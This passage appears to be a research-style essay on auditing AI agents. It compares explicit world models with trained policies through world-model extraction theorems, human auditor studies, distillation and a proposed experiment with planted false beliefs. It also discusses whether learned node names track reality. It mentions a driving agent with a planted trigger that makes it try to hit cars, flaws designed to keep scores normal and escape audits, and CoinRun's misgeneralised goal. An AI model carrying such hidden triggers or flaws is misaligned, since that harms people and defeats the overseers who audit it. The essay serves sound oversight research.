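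The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent sees the current state in full. The agent must accept goals as inputs, where each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state $s$ and take action $a$ there, then be in state $s'$ at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as an optimal agent would.

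The procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often pushing a stuck door opens it, and the true probability is 0.7. The auditor gives the agent a goal that involves pushing the door on ten occasions. The agent can meet the goal by taking action A now and then getting at most $k$ successes, or by taking action B now and then getting more than $k$. Actions A and B only show which bet the agent has chosen.

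With $k=6$, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a perfect agent takes action B. With $k=7$, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it takes action A. The auditor tries every value of $k$, sees the choice change at seven, and estimates the probability as 7/10. Repeating this for each state, action and possible next state gives a complete model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that for a true probability $p$, the error of the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

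$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ that can handle goals of 1,000 sub-goals gives an estimate with an error of at most 0.022. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer goals. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal for all its goals without its choices narrowing down the environment's probabilities.

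They also tried the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each agent learned from a record of random moves. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, this error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

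*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose some actions at random. The result for agents that choose at random requires $\delta$ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. The paper also shows that a far smaller set of goals is enough.

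Richens and colleagues suggest that auditors could use such methods to extract a world model from a capable agent whose environment the auditors do not understand. However, the method supplies only the probabilities, so the auditor must already have a list of the environment's states and be able to express goals in terms of them. Each combination of state, action and next state also needs its own series of bets, which is manageable for 20 states but not for Pacman's $10^{60}$.

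Rare events, which auditors often care about most, are another weak point. Suppose an action causes an accident 1% of the time. For an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and goals made up of about 100 sub-goals, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than the accident's probability. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would require the agent to handle goals of about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never have had to learn such unlikely transitions.

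The recovered model describes the environment and may differ from what the agent believes about it. An agent with an accurate model might plan badly, and its choices would then understate what it has learned. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs if its choices are close to optimal according to those beliefs. An auditor would have to establish separately that this condition holds, and an agent that did not try to win some of the bets would violate it. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

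The method also takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare it with the older problems of planning, which derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their method infers the world model from behaviour and a goal, so an auditor who knows neither the model nor the goal cannot use it to find both. The theorem does not cover the CoinRun agent, which does not take goals as inputs. Even a perfect model of its levels would not have revealed that the agent was running to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

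## Has anyone measured which kind is easier to audit?

A brief search found no study that directly tests which kind of agent is easier to audit. The specialists who analyzed the Sokoban, chess and maze networks showed what skilled people can recover with enough time, but not whether the same people would have learned more, or learned it sooner, from an explicit-model agent. A direct test would involve building an explicit-model agent and an end-to-end trained policy that perform the same task equally well, planting the same flaw in both, and counting how many auditors find it in each. Several studies have parts of this design, but they measure different things.

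### Reading, predicting and finding flaws

Some researchers measure how quickly a person, or a computer standing in for one, can work through an agent's rules. Others measure how accurately people predict what the agent will do. A third group measures what share of the agent's flaws people find (recall) and what share of their reports describe real flaws (precision).

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. Anyone watching the gridworld agent in its corner could predict that it would wait there, without noticing that it has no evidence for the traps it believes in.

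Predicting what an agent will do is the simplest auditing skill to test. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which participants see a readable policy and work out by hand which action the agent would take. Participants also rate how much they trust the agent, but people can trust a flawed agent. Panda, Das and colleagues (2024) examine how to score such predictions. In the tiger task, opening a door and listening again can be almost equally good, so if predictions were scored only as right or wrong, an auditor who correctly judged the choice to be close would often be marked wrong.

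To assess how well people find an agent's flaws, *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) counts how many abnormal decisions they identified and, separately, how many of their reports were mistaken. It also measures how the agent's performance changes when someone corrects the reported decisions, which shows whether the flaws mattered.

### One agent, with and without its search tree

The closest to a direct test is a small study by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. Their agent plays Tug of War, a game they made with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. In each of up to 40 rounds, the players buy buildings that produce three types of soldier, which beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Destroying either of the opponent's bases wins the game.

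The agent searches two rounds ahead using three neural networks. One predicts the next state of the game, one ranks the available actions, and one estimates the chance of winning. A predicted state consists of readable quantities, such as the health of each base and the number of soldiers in each part of a lane. The agent's world model is therefore separate from its planner, but the model is a trained network, and the agent does not assign probabilities to alternative models.

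Dodge and colleagues recruited 22 people who knew strategy games but had taken no AI courses. One group could explore the search tree. The other saw only the present state and the value of each action, which is all an agent without a world model could show. Both groups watched the same agent make the same moves, so the agent's competence was equal for both. At seven points in one game, participants predicted the next move, watched it, spent two minutes with the explanation and answered questions about what had happened and why. The researchers then counted the remarks that clearly drew on the explanation.

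| Type of remark | Action values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report | 4 | 9 |

In all four bug reports from the group without the tree, participants objected to the agent's strategy, such as leaving money unspent. Participants with the tree did too, but they also pointed to specific forecasts that had turned out wrong. Among the 15 participants who rated their workload, the tree group found the task less mentally demanding (a median of 11 against 14.5) but more frustrating (9 against 3).

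These numbers are small, and nobody checked the bug reports against a list of real flaws. Remarks that the explanation was confusing were also counted as bug reports. Some wrong forecasts may have been reasonable, since the game involves chance and an opponent whose choices are hidden.

A bigger problem is that the second group audited the planning agent with most of its reasoning hidden, rather than a trained policy. They also had none of the tools that researchers use to inspect networks. The study therefore suggests that seeing an agent's forecasts helps people criticise it, but not that a network of equal skill would be harder to audit.

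The tree also misled some readers. In an earlier round with 11 participants, several became certain of the agent's long-term plan, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead and the tree showed no such plan.

### How many flaws do people find?

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, scored people against a list of ten real flaws in the same kind of agent. The researchers found the flaws by searching for forecasts that break the game's rules. In one, the agent predicts two new immortals, a type of soldier, in a lane where a single building can produce only one per round. Half the flaws were in the world model and half in the network that estimates the chance of winning. Early testers rarely spotted some of the subtler flaws, so the researchers exaggerated them.

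The 65 participants knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They all saw the same part of the search tree, which contained every flaw, and had between 10 and 40 minutes for each of two points in the game. Half searched as they liked. The others followed a review procedure that required them to finish one line of the tree before starting the next and to state what was wrong, why, and what they would change. Participants earned credit for marking the right place and for describing the flaw correctly.

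Recall averaged 23.3% with the procedure and 8.0% without it, and precision averaged 17.9% with it and 11.6% without. The group with the procedure also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of its advantage. Everyone in the group without the procedure missed one particular flaw.

The study's design may partly explain the low scores. Sessions lasted only two hours, and the researchers deliberately did not define a flaw, telling participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." But the participants knew the type of game and had a readable tree, and even with a procedure to follow they missed more than three quarters of the flaws. Nobody has run the same test on a policy network, so we can't tell whether auditors would find more or less than 23.3% of the flaws there. Differences in procedure could also distort a comparison between two kinds of agent, since a better procedure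 alone could nearly triple the recall of one group of auditors.

Experts found serious flaws in this type of agent without a checklist. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five people who had developed the software or designed the agent spent about four hours examining 13 lost games, concentrating on moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning fell sharply. The agent sometimes predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules make impossible. It also predicted different numbers of soldiers in one lane depending on purchases in the other, and continued planning after predicting that it had already lost.

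The team then wrote a script to look for rising health in every saved tree from six lost games, and found it in four of the games, shortly before the defeat. This is an advantage of a readable world model, because once a person has noticed one impossible forecast, a computer can check all the others. With a trained policy, an auditor would first have to find forecasts inside the network, if it makes any.

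Lam and colleagues had no comparison group and no count of the flaws the team missed. They note that errors in the tree do not always affect the agent's choice of action, so an agent whose tree has many errors may still play well. They also expect trees to become harder to read when an agent represents states in a learned code instead of in terms of health and soldiers.

### Networks rewritten as short programs

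Distillation trains a simpler policy to copy a network's actions, so that an auditor can read the copy instead of the network. In the more successful versions, the copy plays the game itself and trains on the actions the network would have taken in the states the copy reaches.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled policies into about 40,000 copies, written as linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks. They converted each copy to plain code with every operation visible, then measured how long the code took to compute an action and how much space it occupied. These measurements are proxies for how easily a person could work out a single action and read the whole policy, which are two parts of what Lipton calls simulatability.

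The decision trees were faster than the networks because a tree follows only one branch to choose an action. But a small network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy had the best combination of reward and readability on every task. A small network was best on LunarLander, which involves landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best on Pong. None of the copies solved the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state.

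The policies in this comparison were not equally competent, although Kohler and colleagues plotted reward against readability so that policies with similar scores can be compared. They did not test readability with human readers, and a program that runs quickly may still contain a flaw that a person would overlook. The decision trees also lack an explicit world model, since they only map states to actions.

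An auditor who reads a copy must also confirm that it behaves like the original. On the simulated robots and Atari games, the copies did not match the original networks' scores on average. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that do match them and that people can explain and edit. But a copy that earns the same average reward may still act differently in rare situations.

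Kohler and colleagues also tested formal verification, an automated form of audit. For LunarLander, an auditor might ask whether the policy could ever push towards the ground when already close to it. A program then either finds such a state or proves that none exists. For the small networks, proofs took exponentially longer as the networks became less readable by the two measures. The researchers did not compare these times with those for trees, which need different software.

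### A visible formula and an overlooked mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so the models were equally accurate.

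In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms relative to bathrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

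The researchers suspected that the formula was drawing attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

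This was a pricing model, not an agent, and the participants were trying to estimate prices, not find flaws. A professional auditor would be more suspicious. But the experiments show that the same display can help people predict what a model will do and make them worse at detecting its mistakes. The formula had no term for the balance of bedrooms and bathrooms, much as the gridworld's location class had no hypothesis for an empty maze, so a reader can understand everything in either model and still miss what it leaves out.

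Two more recent studies with human auditors vary the explanation but not the kind of agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 70 people, lasting a median of 21 minutes, that tested whether explanations drawn from a world model help non-experts identify why an agent failed. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students used one of two explanation tools to look for a planted trigger in a driving agent. One version of the agent switched from normal driving to trying to hit other cars. This is close to the planted flaw that a direct test needs, but the study had no explicit-model agent for comparison.

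### A matched experiment

The tiger task is small enough to use for the missing comparison. MC-AIXI-CTW already plays it well, a memory network like the one in the bandit study could probably learn it, and the correct belief after any series of reports is easy to calculate.

Suppose the designer adds a lamp and a bell, each either on or off whenever the agent listens. This takes two more observation bits, so the explicit agent needs 11 context trees. In the first of four training environments, the lamp and bell don't affect the report. The report is reversed when the lamp is on in the second, when the bell is on in the third, and only when both are on in the fourth. When the report is reversed, hearing the tiger on the left means it is probably on the right. Reports are equally informative in all four environments, and a good agent can earn about the same in each.

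During training, each signal is on half the time, so both kinds of agent have plenty of chances to learn what it means. The designer then stops all learning and moves the agents to a test environment where the signals mean nothing. Agents from three of the training environments now have a false belief. An agent that learned to reverse reports made with the lamp on will open the left-hand door after two such reports of the tiger on the left. That choice has an expected reward of −96.7 points, against +6.7 for the right-hand door.

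If the condition that triggers the false belief occurs on one listen in a thousand, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two loses about 0.01 points per step on average, so its score would look normal.

Planting the flaw through training makes it comparable in both agents. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to generate controlled variations of an agent, but a direct edit to a context tree has no obvious equivalent in a network. The designer would still have to check that the two agents earn within, say, 0.05 points per step of each other and choose the same action after at least 60 of the 64 possible pairs of reports. Any pair of agents that fails should be retrained or left out.

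There would be four groups of auditors, two for each kind of agent. Everyone knows the rules of the test environment and can try 20 histories of their choice. Without this limit they could simply try all 64 pairs, which would be impossible in a realistic task. One group for each kind of agent sees only the actions that follow. The other group can also look inside:

- For the explicit-model agent, auditors see the counts, the forecasts and the saved search tree. A forecast that the tiger is on the right, after two reports of "left" with the lamp on, would expose the false belief.
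- For the network, they see the weights and activations and can use tools to train probes and overwrite activations.

The groups that see only the agents' actions should do about equally well with both kinds of agent. If they don't, the agents were not properly matched. The main comparison is how much access to the agents' internals improves the results for each kind.

Each auditor examines four agents of the same kind, with 30 minutes for each. The flaws are drawn at random so that nobody can work out the last one by elimination, and some agents have none. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) let participants answer "can't tell" when asked which of two agents was malfunctioning, and auditors here should have that option too. All auditors follow the same review procedure and write down what they expect each agent to do before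 seeing its internals.

The experiment would record the measures separately:

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes until the first correct report of a flaw |
| Prediction | Error in the probabilities given to the agent's actions in ten new histories |
| Recall | Share of flawed agents for which the auditor names the right trigger |
| False alarms | Share of sound agents in which the auditor reports a flaw |

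With 64 auditors in each of four groups, or 256 people in all, a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Testing whether access helps more with one kind of agent than with the other would take about twice as many people. The network groups need auditors who can use probes, and these are scarce, so a first trial might be able to detect only large differences.

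The designer could then repeat the experiment with more signals. Two signals give 64 possible pairs of reports, and six give 16,384. The context trees would have to branch on all the extra bits, making them slower to learn and longer to read. Auditing both agents at each number of signals, for as long as they perform equally well, would show whether any advantage of the explicit-model agent grows or shrinks.

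## Do the names in an explicit model mean what they say?

In the proposed tiger experiment, auditors can trust that the bit called "lamp" tracks the lamp, because the designer connected the two. When a model learns its own variables, someone has to name them afterwards, and the names may be wrong.

### The argument from random labels

Much of the apparent readability of explicit models comes from their names, according to the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. As a formula, the diagram is

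$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{sprinkler},\text{rain})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet}).$$

To use it, a computer needs a table of numbers for each factor, and the words make no difference to the calculation. With arbitrary symbols in their place, the formula becomes

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1)\,P(x_4\mid x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5\mid x_4),$$

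and every forecast stays the same. Wentworth notes that this could just as well be a model of his sleep. Room temperature and exercise both depend on the season, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. Someone who saw only the symbols couldn't tell which model it was. Even if they knew it was about pavement, they couldn't tell from the arrows whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ was rain, since the two have matching positions. The numbers might give a hint, because one is more common in spring and the other in summer.

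Wentworth compares this with interpreting a neural network, where a typical success would be finding that a neuron reliably activates when there is a tree in the picture, and so learning what it corresponds to in the world. The equivalent task for a causal diagram is to work out what a node tracks without using its label. Wentworth considers the two tasks basically identical and thinks people are no better at one than at the other. He adds that a node called "sprinkler" can give the impression that we know what it means, while unnamed neurons at least make our ignorance obvious.

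The argument depends on his view that interpretability consists entirely of connecting a model's internals to things in the world. An auditor does need that connection to say what an agent believes about rain. But even with random labels, the auditor could see that a forecast ignores $x_3$ or is based on only four observations.

### Who decides what a node means?

One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". A neural network would be readable too if people chose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. People wrote most of the models they call interpretable, such as the gridworld agents' hypotheses.

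Wentworth answered that nobody can write a model by hand that does what deep learning does, so a fair comparison has to include learning on both sides. He also thought that variables in large hand-written programs sometimes stop matching their names, which is a milder form of the same problem, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

Another commenter, Alex Khripin, noted that in traditional systems the value of "season" might come from a calendar and that of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. An auditor can then check either name by looking at where its value comes from. A trained network might learn to overrule the valve sensor when other evidence disagrees. This could protect it against a broken sensor, but it would be hard to tell when the network was doing this.

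Khripin also described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. He called it interpretable because anyone who reads its rule can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth called it uninterpretable, at least as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees. Either way, someone who reads the rule can replace the wrong name, "tree", with a better one, "green", without running any tests, but only if the rule that leads from the sensor to the node is short enough to read.

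### Structure without names

Even a learned model can be partly readable. xuan, an MIT doctoral student who works on probabilistic programming (writing models as programs that make random choices), distinguished readable structure from readable names. In most such work, xuan wrote, people design the set of possible programs so that the parts have meanings people can follow, and learning only chooses among combinations of those parts.

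xuan gave two examples. Lake and others (2015) used programs that draw handwritten characters. Each program builds a character from pen strokes and rules for joining them, so a reader can see how the model thinks someone drew the letter. Saad and others (2019) used programs that describe how a quantity changes over time. These combine a few basic patterns, such as a steady trend and a repeating cycle, and can switch from one pattern to another at a particular date. Suppose the method samples 100 programs from the posterior for a shop's monthly sales, and 80 contain a cycle. The model then gives a probability of about 80% that sales are cyclical.

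Learning cannot change the mathematical meaning of "cycle" in this model, but the program doesn't identify what in the world repeats. The model therefore has structural readability, while its naming readability is limited to the mathematical pattern. For example, a yearly cycle in ice cream sales could be due to the weather or to school holidays, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts for a cold August.

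Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* argues, following the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, that deep learning cannot be satisfactorily explained because a network's internal representations do not really stand for anything. Symbolic systems, by contrast, have rules for combining symbols and matching rules for what the combinations mean. This argument is about structure, and it gives no way to check that a learned symbol called "rain" tracks rain. The Sokoban network is also evidence against the claim about networks, since Taufeeque and colleagues assigned meanings to most of its channels and could change the agent's moves by overwriting them.

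Current systems mix written and learned parts. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) announced a talk on probabilistic programs that engineers partly write, while other parts are learned from data or generated from natural language. According to the announcement, these programs can report which information they have, which they lack and why, unlike neural networks. The names in such a report have a fixed meaning for the parts that engineers wrote, but someone still has to test the names for the learned parts.

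### A node called "rain"

A wrong name can survive a reasonable check. Suppose, for example, that a program learns a model of a garden from 1,000 days of records, which contain the season, a camera picture of the pavement, whether the roof was wet and whether anyone slipped. The program adds its own on/off node, which it sets from the picture and uses to predict whether the roof is wet and whether anyone slips.

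Out of 1,000 days, it rained on 300. On 20 others a sprinkler wet the pavement but not the roof, and on the remaining 680 everything was dry. The node was on for exactly the 320 days with wet pavement. A designer compares it with the weather service's data, finds that the two agree on 980 days and that the node was never off when it rained, and names it "rain".

The mistake matters when the sprinkler runs more often. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a dry summer, and the sprinkler runs on 60% of the others. The node is then on for 64 days in 100, and it rains on only 10 of them. The model learned that the roof is wet 94% of the time when the node is on (300 times out of 320), but the true figure is now 16%. An agent that uses this model to decide when to water plants on the roof would let them dry out and log "rain" as the reason.

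To find the mistake, an auditor needs a situation in which the two names make different predictions.

| Situation | If the node tracks rain | If the node tracks wet pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on open pavement | On | On |
| Clear sky, sprinkler off | Off | Off |
| Clear sky, sprinkler on | Off | On |
| Rain, pavement under a canopy | On | Off |

The simplest test is to turn on the sprinkler under a clear sky and look at the node. If the node turns on, it isn't tracking rain. Even if the node gives the wrong value 5% of the time, a single test in which it turns on favours "wet pavement" over "rain" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Past records are much less informative. A random sample of 50 days from the training period has a 36% chance of including no sprinkler days, in which case the two names fit equally well.

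Changing the node inside the model would be a poor test here because it would appear to confirm the wrong name. If the auditor sets the node to "on", the model forecasts a 94% chance of a wet roof, about what one would expect from a node for rain. But the model learned that figure from the same 1,000 days that misled the designer.

The sprinkler test rules out "rain" as the right name for the node, but it doesn't prove that "wet pavement" is right. Wet concrete is dark, so the node might respond to any dark patch in the picture. Laying a dry black mat on the pavement would distinguish "wet pavement" from "dark patch", but someone has to think of that test, just as someone had to think of moving the coin in CoinRun.

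Researchers who interpret networks have run into the same difficulty. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that their field relied too much on intuition, including when reading single neurons, and that this had sometimes produced illusory progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation of a network to describe causes and to be falsifiable. The claim "this node is rain" is falsifiable, since a test with the sprinkler could refute it. An auditor could reasonably hold the names in a learned explicit model to the same standard.

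### Can language models supply the names?

xuan was hopeful that programs could produce good names automatically. Some researchers were already using natural language to guide the search for programs, which should lead to concepts closer to those people use. Others were training language models to restore meaningful names to code after someone had scrambled them. That is Wentworth's thought experiment in reverse, and xuan expected the technique to work on learned programs as well.

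A language model that names a variable from the surrounding code relies on how the program uses that variable. In the garden model, the node depends on the season, is associated with a wet roof and makes slips more likely. "Rain" is the obvious guess, so a language model would probably make the same mistake as the designer. Its suggestion would save the auditor time by providing a name to test, but the auditor would still have to test it.

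Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, doubted that either kind of readability would last as models grew. He accepted that a small model of handwritten characters is structurally readable. But he pictured future researchers trying to build a single model of the whole world, covering the usual colour of tyres, which clothes are out of place after Labor Day, and when a certain inequality might help with a mathematics problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated, and he expected its structure to become unreadable too. He also asked how anyone would automatically attach English labels to the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used in writing a speech.

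Some useful concepts may have no short English name. A comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* suggests that deep learning works because it is free to develop its own concepts, but that this freedom removes any guarantee that the result will look simple in human concepts. Designers can push a system towards symbolic programs, but it may stop working if they push too hard.

Testing also takes time. If each name needs ten tests of five minutes each, an auditor can check the five names in Wentworth's diagram in just over four hours, but a million names would take 95 years of continuous testing. Computers could run many of these tests in simulation, though someone would have to trust the simulator's own labels. Byrnes and xuan also disagreed about whether a capable model needs that many parts.

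### Translating between a machine's model and a person's

An auditor can also make mistakes when the model is right. Suppose a better model of the garden has separate, accurate nodes for rain and for the sprinkler, but nobody knows which nodes they are. The auditor trains a translator, a small program that reads all the nodes and answers "Is it raining?" To get answers to train it on, the auditor asks people who can see only the pavement camera, and they say yes on all 320 wet days.

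A translator that reports the rain node disagrees with these people on the 20 sprinkler days, while one that predicts what a person would conclude from the picture agrees with them on all 1,000 days. Training therefore favours the translator that repeats people's mistakes, even though the model contains the right answer. If the auditor removes the 20 misleading days, both translators get a perfect score, so the remaining data don't favour the accurate one.

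In a 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center described the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves, and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge. The report represented both the machine's understanding and the person's as Bayesian networks. Writing the machine's model out as a graph therefore doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor still has to match its nodes with those in the person's graph.

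xuan expected readable world models to reduce the need for such methods. This is plausible if people fix the meaning of the nodes before learning starts, since no translator is then necessary. If the model invents its own nodes, the need remains.

One way to judge a proposed translation is causal abstraction, which xuan recommended to safety researchers and which Geiger, Icard and Potts have applied to neural networks. They start with a simple model in human terms and check whether the causal effects of its parts summarise those of the corresponding parts of the network. A common test is to copy a value from one run of the network into another. Suppose an auditor believes that a certain unit stands for rain. Copying its value from a sprinkler day to a dry day should then change nothing, because it rained on neither. If the forecast of slipping rises, the name is wrong. Copying the value from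 a rainy day wouldn't show whether the unit stands for rain or wet pavement, because the forecast should rise in either case.

Newer tools train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that these answers might describe a model as reasoning about being evaluated when the activations do not contain that information. It describes one group of these tools, called activation oracles, as closer to a learned interface than to an account of the mechanism. An auditor would have the same reason for caution as with the garden translator, because an answer that sounds right may reflect what people expect to hear. The auditor can test the answer by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as the answer implies.

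### Is a node cheaper to test than a neuron?

A commenter suggested to Wentworth that parts built to do a job people have defined can stay understandable at a larger scale than parts optimised end to end. Wentworth agreed that a probabilistic model of the same system would be more interpretable by some amount, but maintained that the central problem was the same for both. The commenter replied that the amount might or might not be large.

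Most of the work in testing a name is the same whether the name is for a node in an explicit model or a neuron in a trained policy. The auditor has to think of rival names, find a situation in which they would imply different activity, and create that situation, for example by turning on a sprinkler.

An explicit model can save time in finding what to test because its nodes are listed. In a network, a concept may be spread over many neurons, and a neuron may take part in many concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No single name fits this neuron, so the auditor has to look for combinations of neurons. There are 130,816 pairs to consider among the bandit network's 512 memory values, compared with 190 in an explicit model with 20 unnamed nodes. Probes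 search these combinations automatically, but they need labelled examples.

An explicit model also makes it easier to see what a node affects, because its arrows show every route by which a change to that node can reach the forecasts. In the maze network, by contrast, editing the cheese channels gave only partial control, because the cheese's position also reached the output by other routes.

Both savings depend on the learned model keeping each concept in one place. Wentworth pointed out that in a large enough causal model, changing a single node would also be the wrong way to change a high-level concept. Learning could spread "rain" across hundreds of nodes that each carry other information too, and the auditor would have to look for combinations of nodes, just as in a network. The Pacman agent already has part of this problem, because an auditor testing its concept of being chased would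 first have to assemble that concept from counts spread across its trees.

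## Must a competent model be too complex to read?

The Pacman agent's representation of being chased is scattered across its trees, partly because bounded trees fit the game badly. A better model class might represent it in one place. Some safety researchers doubt that this would help for long, because they think the world is so complicated that a model containing enough knowledge for real-world work has to be enormous, whatever its architecture.

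### Where the facts have to go

Byrnes made this argument in a comment on an essay by Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI. He asked whether the source code of a generally intelligent system would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write in every such fact, as the long-running Cyc project tried to do, the code becomes hopelessly complicated. If they don't, the code must define an algorithm that learns about tyres. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the algorithm that trained GPT-3 was also short and clear, and it produced a language model with 175 billion parameters.

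A large model can be too complex to read even when it is written as a graph. Byrnes pointed out that 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes would be as hard to read as 175 billion network weights. A graph with only 175,000 arrows might be manageable, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words, and a model with that vocabulary would have fewer than nine arrows for all the knowledge associated with each word.

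In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) thinks that obviously no other kind of model would be simpler if it predicted human text as well as GPT-4, a leading language model of the time. Networks trained on images build detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Text can describe anything that exists or could exist, and much that couldn't, so a model that predicts it well must represent much more than an image network does.

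Nobody has built the rival model, so this is a prediction. One objection is that a simpler model that predicts as well very probably exists. 1a3orn replied that people also have to be able to find it. One can convert many neural networks into decision trees that behave identically, but a search that started with trees might never find them. 1a3orn also expects the difficulty to be greatest at the start, and recalls that Tycho Brahe's vast tables of astronomical data enabled Kepler to discover his laws.

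Wyeth (2025) goes further in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn, modify itself and eventually look like noise. He calls the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support. He draws on experience with neural networks and on three mathematical results, which are a theorem about prediction, a fact about compressed data and a theorem about fast programs.

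### Legg's theorem

The theorem about prediction comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). Legg considered predictors, which are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. The complexity $K$ of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

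Legg proved that a predictor $p$ that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of about $n$ or more:

$$K(p)>n-c.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the programming language but not on $n$.

The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence that contradicts it at every step:

$$x_{k+1}=1-p(x_1\ldots x_k).$$

The predictor $p$ gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But a program can generate the sequence by running $p$ and flipping each prediction. This program needs only $c$ bits beyond those for $p$, so the sequence has complexity at most $K(p)+c$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, this one must have complexity greater than $n$, so $K(p)+c>n$.

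A predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit is wrong at every step on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the alternating bits of the earlier example. Context tree weighting learns that sequence easily, but a different sequence makes it wrong at every step. With a maximum depth of one, a starting context of 0, and ties counted as a guess of 0, that sequence begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because each bit of the sequence can be whichever one the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

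Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, by describing a predictor of about $n+2\log_2 n$ bits that learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that produce output forever. At each step it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits until that many have produced enough bits, then copies the next bit from the first one that matches the history. No general method can compute the stored number, so nobody can write the predictor down for large $n$, even though it exists.

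The result extends to agents, because an agent that wants reward has to predict which actions will bring it.

### From a long program to an unreadable one

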